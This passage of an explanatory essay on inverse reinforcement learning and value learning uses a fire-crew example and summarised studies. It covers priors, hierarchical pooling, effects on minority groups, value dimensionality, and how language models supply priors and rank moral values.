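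Demonstrators who are all far from optimal can together reveal nearly as much as an optimal demonstrator would, as long as their strengths cover enough of the task. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and gave 100 demonstrations. The researchers measured how far the true best policy fell short under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a method that fitted a noisy choice model to the pooled demonstrations, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Because only one demonstrator knew how to use each portal, ignoring that portal looked like the preferred choice in the pooled data.

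They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, with up to five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the noisy choice method. Giving every answer the same score would have resulted in 50%.

For the fire crew, suppose the learner considers only the advantage of protecting the person, which is actually 2.2. The crew that misjudges 60% of conflicts loses about 1.4 per conflict. If the learner uses that loss as the limit, it can conclude only that the advantage is between −3.8 and 2.2. This range doesn't settle the ranking, whereas the noisy choice model ranked property first with high confidence. A second crew with the same priorities and accurate beliefs loses only 0.22 per conflict. Adding this crew narrows the range to between −0.24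 and 2.2, which rules out anything more than a slight preference for property.

The result depends heavily on the limits. If the learner assumes the first crew loses at most 0.5 per conflict, the advantage can't be more than 0.8, which excludes the true value. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits when the right ones are unknown, then tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. For a fire service, that monitoring would require independent evidence of what the crew was trying to do.

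## What prior knowledge and other people's choices can save

In the last section, a second fire crew's choices narrowed the range of possible priorities only because the learner assumed that both crews had the same ones. Other crews' choices can help even when their priorities differ, because the learner can infer from those choices which priorities are common and use this knowledge as a prior.

### How many call-outs a prior replaces

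Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the observations, so a prior can take the place of observations. If the learner has good reason to think that 99 crews in 100 put lives above property, it starts at odds of 99 to 1. A learner that starts at even odds needs about 750 call-outs to reach the same level of confidence.

If a crew follows its ranking nine times in ten, each factor of nine in the prior odds for the correct ranking gives the learner a lead of one conflict, which saves 250 call-outs. A prior that favors the wrong ranking adds about as many call-outs as a correct one would save. The table shows the average number of call-outs before the learner reaches odds of 99 to 1 for either ranking.

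| Prior odds that lives come first | Lives-first crew | Property-first crew | Chance of misjudging the property-first crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 750 | 750 | 0.1% |
| 9 to 1 | 500 | 980 | 1.2% |
| 99 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the learner ranks lives first before reading any of the log. This ranking is correct for 99 crews in 100, the required accuracy, but every error falls on a crew with unusual priorities. If the learner read the log anyway, it would need about 750 call-outs from a property-first crew before property became the more likely answer, and 1,250 to reach odds of 99 to 1 for property.

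A long log can overcome even a badly overconfident prior, unless that prior gives the true ranking zero probability. If the prior odds against the true ranking are a million to one, cancelling them takes a lead of seven conflicts, or about 1,750 call-outs.

### Estimating the population first

A hierarchical model learns its prior from other people's choices. It assumes that each person's weights come from a population with some mean and spread, estimates both from everyone's choices, and uses them to help estimate each individual's weights. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) describes the effect as partial pooling, in which each person's estimate moves partway towards the group mean, which reduces overfitting.

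Suppose that when one percentage point of risk conflicts with $100,000 of property, the advantage of protecting the person averages 2.2 across crews, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About 7% of crews would then put property first. In terms of Fisher information, the population contributes 1/1.5², or 0.44, and the crew's own five conflicts contribute 5 × 0.09, or 0.45. The estimate therefore falls about halfway between the average crew and the estimate from this crew's log alone, and the prior provides about as much information as 1,000 call-outs.

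The saving depends on how much crews agree. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior would be worth 44 conflicts, but with a standard deviation of 3 it would be worth little more than one.

Pooling still requires collecting the other logs. Estimating the average to within 0.2 would take roughly 110 logs with five conflicts in each, or 110,000 call-outs. Pooling therefore makes sense when a learner has to estimate the priorities of many crews, or when the logs already exist. The learner also needs more than one conflict from at least some crews. With only one from each, it couldn't distinguish a population in which every crew protects the person 90% of the time from one in which 90% of crews always do and the rest never do.

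Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), using data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 who had each judged 13 dilemmas. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its accuracy rose as the sample grew, even though it still had only eight answers from each person. A version that treated each person separately did not improve.

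Their model also estimates which weights go together. For example, a culture that values infants highly probably values pregnant women highly too. This could help a lot with rare conflicts. Suppose that crews which strongly prefer property to time also tend to prefer lives to property, with a correlation of 0.6. Learning the first preference exactly would then be as informative as seeing nearly three conflicts between lives and property, which would take about 560 call-outs. The log's 25 conflicts between property and time, which gave no information about lives in earlier sections, would become useful evidence about them.

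Watching several people can also help to separate priorities from rules. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, point out that everyone in a place shares its norms, while desires vary from person to person. They asked 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table. Participants thought a tray-return norm was less likely after seeing this, but more likely again if an onlooker then asked the diner to return the tray. Three versions of a Bayesian model predicted judgments about this story and one about littering, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. Similarly, a value learner could use a fire chief's reprimand to help infer whether a full search is a rule or the crew's own preference.

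### Groups with different priorities

A single average describes a population badly if it contains distinct groups. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend value-system learning from one agent to a society. They assume that people broadly agree on what each value means and differ in how much weight they give it. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

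1. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best match that person's comparisons of trajectories.
2. It adjusts each group's weights, and the shared definitions of the values, to fit the people assigned to them.

As it learns, it also generates new trajectories and asks some of the people to compare them.

One test used 15 simulated firefighters in a burning building, three for each of five ways of weighing professional practice against saving lives at all costs. Before the extra questions began, each firefighter supplied 100 comparisons based on their overall priorities and 100 on each value. The algorithm found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. The groups' weights predicted 96.8% of held-out comparisons, against 92.2% for an earlier algorithm. In a driving task with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, the algorithm found only four to six groups and predicted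 90.8%.

Once the groups are known, the learner only has to choose among a few candidates for a new crew, which takes far fewer conflicts than estimating weights from scratch. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) applies a similar idea to a tutoring system, which learns a mixture of user types from completed sessions and adapts to each new student after the student chooses between two answers a few times. The students in that study were also simulated.

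### What pooling does to minorities

Pooling makes the learner more accurate about typical people and less accurate about unusual ones. With the population above, the learner ranks property first only if the crew protects the person at most once in its five conflicts. Without pooling, it would follow the majority of the five. The table shows how often each learner gets the ranking right.

| Learner | Typical crew, which protects the person 90% of the time | Property-first crew, which does so 27% of the time |
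|---|---|---|
| Uses only the crew's own five conflicts | 99.1% | 88% |
| Pools with other crews | 99.95% | 59% |

If the assumed spread of priorities across crews is right, pooling makes fewer mistakes overall, because typical crews are much more common than unusual ones. But the learner can still get an unusual crew wrong by replacing its priorities with its neighbours'. More conflicts from that crew would correct the error, though pooling is most attractive when there are few conflicts to learn from.

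Grouping people can protect a minority if the algorithm detects it. In the firefighter test, the algorithm found four groups instead of five, so at least two sets of priorities shared a group. Small groups are easy to miss because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge a grouping partly by its average accuracy. If the comparisons resembled the fire log, property-first crews, who make up 7% of crews, would differ from the rest in 0.5% of cases. Giving them their own group would raise average accuracy by only 0.035 percentage points.

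A minority can also suffer from what the majority values. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to pooling Moral Machine judgments because a culture might value members of a minority ethnic group less. More data would only reproduce that prejudice more accurately. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) combined 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people into one summary model, so its sample was hardly too small.

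The forum post *Data for IRL* concludes that other people's behaviour can serve as a prior for a new person, and that the data should come from many different groups. I think this variety matters more for priorities than for most things a learner might pool, because a group's distinctive priorities may show up only in rare conflicts.

### Whether values have few dimensions

A prior can also restrict the form that values take. Another forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels. It applies Abbeel and Ng's formula to values with 10 and 1,000 dimensions, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

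| Discount factor | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless if it took 20 billion samples, but might be possible with about 200 times fewer.

This treats a sufficient number of demonstrations as a necessary one. The post's footnote says that the number "suffices", and Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment estimated 15 features from a single demonstration. If the formula did give a minimum, values with ten dimensions would require 120 million demonstrations, so having so few dimensions would not make them easy to learn.

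The post also describes the error of 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. But with a discount factor of 0.99, total reward can reach 100, so an error of 0.1 is only 0.1% of the range. A 10% tolerance would reduce the worst figure from 21 billion to about 2.1 million.

The direction of the argument is easier to defend, and it is the only part in which the post claims confidence. When the features are known, the expected weighted error grows in proportion to the number of weights, so 1,000 weights take about 100 times as much data as 10. But learning can be slow even with few dimensions. The fire crew has only three values, and the learner still has to wait 200 call-outs for each conflict between lives and property.

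One commenter supported the post with evidence that language models represent good and bad along one or a few internal directions. Another replied that a model probably has only a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with a single number. The direction works because of what the rest of the model has already learned about elephants. A commenter also doubted that evolution's bottleneck keeps human values simple, because any effective learning algorithm favours simple solutions, and a brain with simple innate rewards can still learn complicated values from complicated experience.

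The post suggests testing whether values have about ten dimensions by checking whether predictions of people's choices stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. Some evidence favours few dimensions. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) describes a simple model of Moral Machine choices that reached 77.1% accuracy, nearly as good as a neural network's. However, both the test and this result rely on average accuracy, which rare conflicts hardly affect.

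### Rewards that change rarely

Another simplifying assumption is sparsity, meaning that rewards change rarely. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider people whose rewards change over time, as a crew's might under a new commander. If the reward can change at every step, infinitely many sequences of rewards fit any behaviour, so they look for the sequence with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain it. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes.

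They tested it on a grid with 25 squares, 50 time steps and five changes of reward.

| Trajectories | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 3.5 |
| 4 million | 4.8 |
| 8 million | 5.0 |

The learner needs many observations because it has to estimate how often the person takes each action on each square at each step. The prior favors simplicity, so with too little data the algorithm misses real changes but doesn't detect false ones. If a fire crew changed commanders, for example, the algorithm might blend the old commander's priorities with the new one's.

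Shehab and colleagues also tried assuming that the reward at every step is a mixture of the same few features, without specifying those features. Their method recovered the two true features, being at home and being at water. On grids with new obstacles, the learned reward performed better than the rewards from two earlier methods and nearly as well as the true reward.

### Inferring values from other values

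People care about many things they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Someone who has never met a scorpion has never shown this preference, but an observer who knows that the person values their health can predict it. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour.

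The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ (expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if it doesn't)

The sum covers each outcome x that o affects. If someone wants to be vaccinated only because it makes flu less likely, r(o) is zero and the vaccine's value comes entirely from preventing flu. An ordinary IRL method might instead assign a positive reward to being vaccinated.

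Suppose the learner knows that the fire crew values a life at $15 million and believes a smoke alarm cuts someone's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points. The alarm should then be worth $30,000 to the crew, even if no alarms appear in the log. The inference also works in reverse, so a crew's willingness to spend its evenings fitting alarms is evidence of how it weighs lives against time.

Inferring instrumental values from basic ones could save a great many observations. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because nearly everyone values their health. The method also requires knowing the person's beliefs, and De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they think it's harmless. Ranking the basic values themselves still requires either observing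 a choice in which they conflict or having a prior about their order.

### Language models as a source of priors

Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people care about. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use one to supply a prior when no data on other people exist. They describe the person and the choice to the model, then ask it for quantities such as how much the person would pay to save an hour of travel. They convert the answers into weights, which a Bayesian learner updates as the person makes choices.

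They tested this on seven datasets, with 100 people from each. The table shows how often each method predicted people's choices before seeing any of those choices. The last column uses surveys of roughly 280 to 1,200 other people.

| Choice | No prior knowledge | Language model's prior | Prior from other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
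| New cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The language model's prior always helped, but a small survey was enough to do better. The prior predicted people's choices about as well as a survey of 6 to 40 people, measured by the probabilities it gave to the choices they actually made. On three of the datasets, a learner without this prior was as accurate as one with it after a single observed choice. Most of the benefit came from the description of the task, and details about the person usually added little.

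The model also gave plausible ranges that were far too narrow. On the Swiss data, Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold before the learner could learn well from new choices. The information in a prior varies with the inverse square of its spread, so a range 16 times too narrow gives the prior 256 times too much weight. In the fire crew example, a prior worth five conflicts would count as nearly 1,300, and the crew's own log would have almost no influence. Arcanjo and colleagues avoided this by setting the spread themselves.

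*From Weights to Words* (2026) offers another safeguard by putting a preference model's inferences into plain language so that the person can correct them. Its experiments included 450 people judging moral dilemmas. A fire chief could use a similar method to spot a wrong prior without waiting for the next conflict.

### How language models rank values themselves

None of the seven datasets involved moral priorities, for which a language model's prior may be less dependable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as causing physical harm or betraying a group. They tested each model at six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

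In 36 of the 60 sets, a ranking existed that matched the model's more probable answer for every pair. Only eight sets passed a stricter test, in which the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether one existed, in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with consistent results at three of the six levels of severity.

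When the researchers averaged each model's answers, the instability disappeared. Four of the five models had similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them. For three of those models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Averaging can also mislead. If a model chooses lives 95% of the time when the question mentions them first and 25% when it mentions them second, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for lives but mostly reflects word order.

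The models had to answer without reasoning first, and they might be more consistent if allowed to reason. They might also be inconsistent because each model has several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings together predicted models' preferences better than one ranking did. Wasson and colleagues tested a related idea, that each choice comes from one of several consistent rankings, and only 13 of their 60 sets fitted it.

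Models can also agree with people about each value separately and still rank the values differently. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how 289 people and several models, including GPT-4o and two from DeepSeek, chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and general health. The models and the people ranked the same two kinds of patient highest and the same two lowest. But people tended to give age more weight than drinking, and many of the models did the opposite. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, as if age came first in a strict ordering, while people sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

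The models' answers also varied less than people's. In a related set of 14 dilemmas, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. A learner that took its prior from a model's repeated answers would probably greatly underestimate how common unusual priorities are.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 real decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and then used them to predict ten more decisions from each person. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 54–58% to 69–77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same decisions, with no knowledge from text, reached 78%.
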